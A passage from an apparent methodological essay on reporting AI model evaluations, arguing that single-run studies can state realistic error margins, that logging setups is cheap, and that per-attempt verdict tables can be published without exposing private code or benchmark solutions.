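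A rule that every study must include nine runs would therefore leave much of the field to large companies. But a tester who can afford only one run can still report it with a realistic margin of error and make a smaller claim. If the tester records the full setup, others can add runs while the model remains available.

Cost is a much weaker argument against reporting. A script can save the model ID, settings, times and outputs during runs the tester is already paying for. Sarkar's checks of the original results needed no new measurements. Poor records also cost other researchers money. Angermeir and colleagues spent about $450 on the translation study and still couldn't tell why the scores differed.

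Publishing raw outputs can expose private code, and it can spoil a benchmark by making correct solutions public. A tester can keep the outputs private, share them with reviewers on request, and still publish a small table with the verdict for every attempt at every task. The table reveals no solutions, and anyone can use it to recalculate the pass rates, the paired differences and their intervals.
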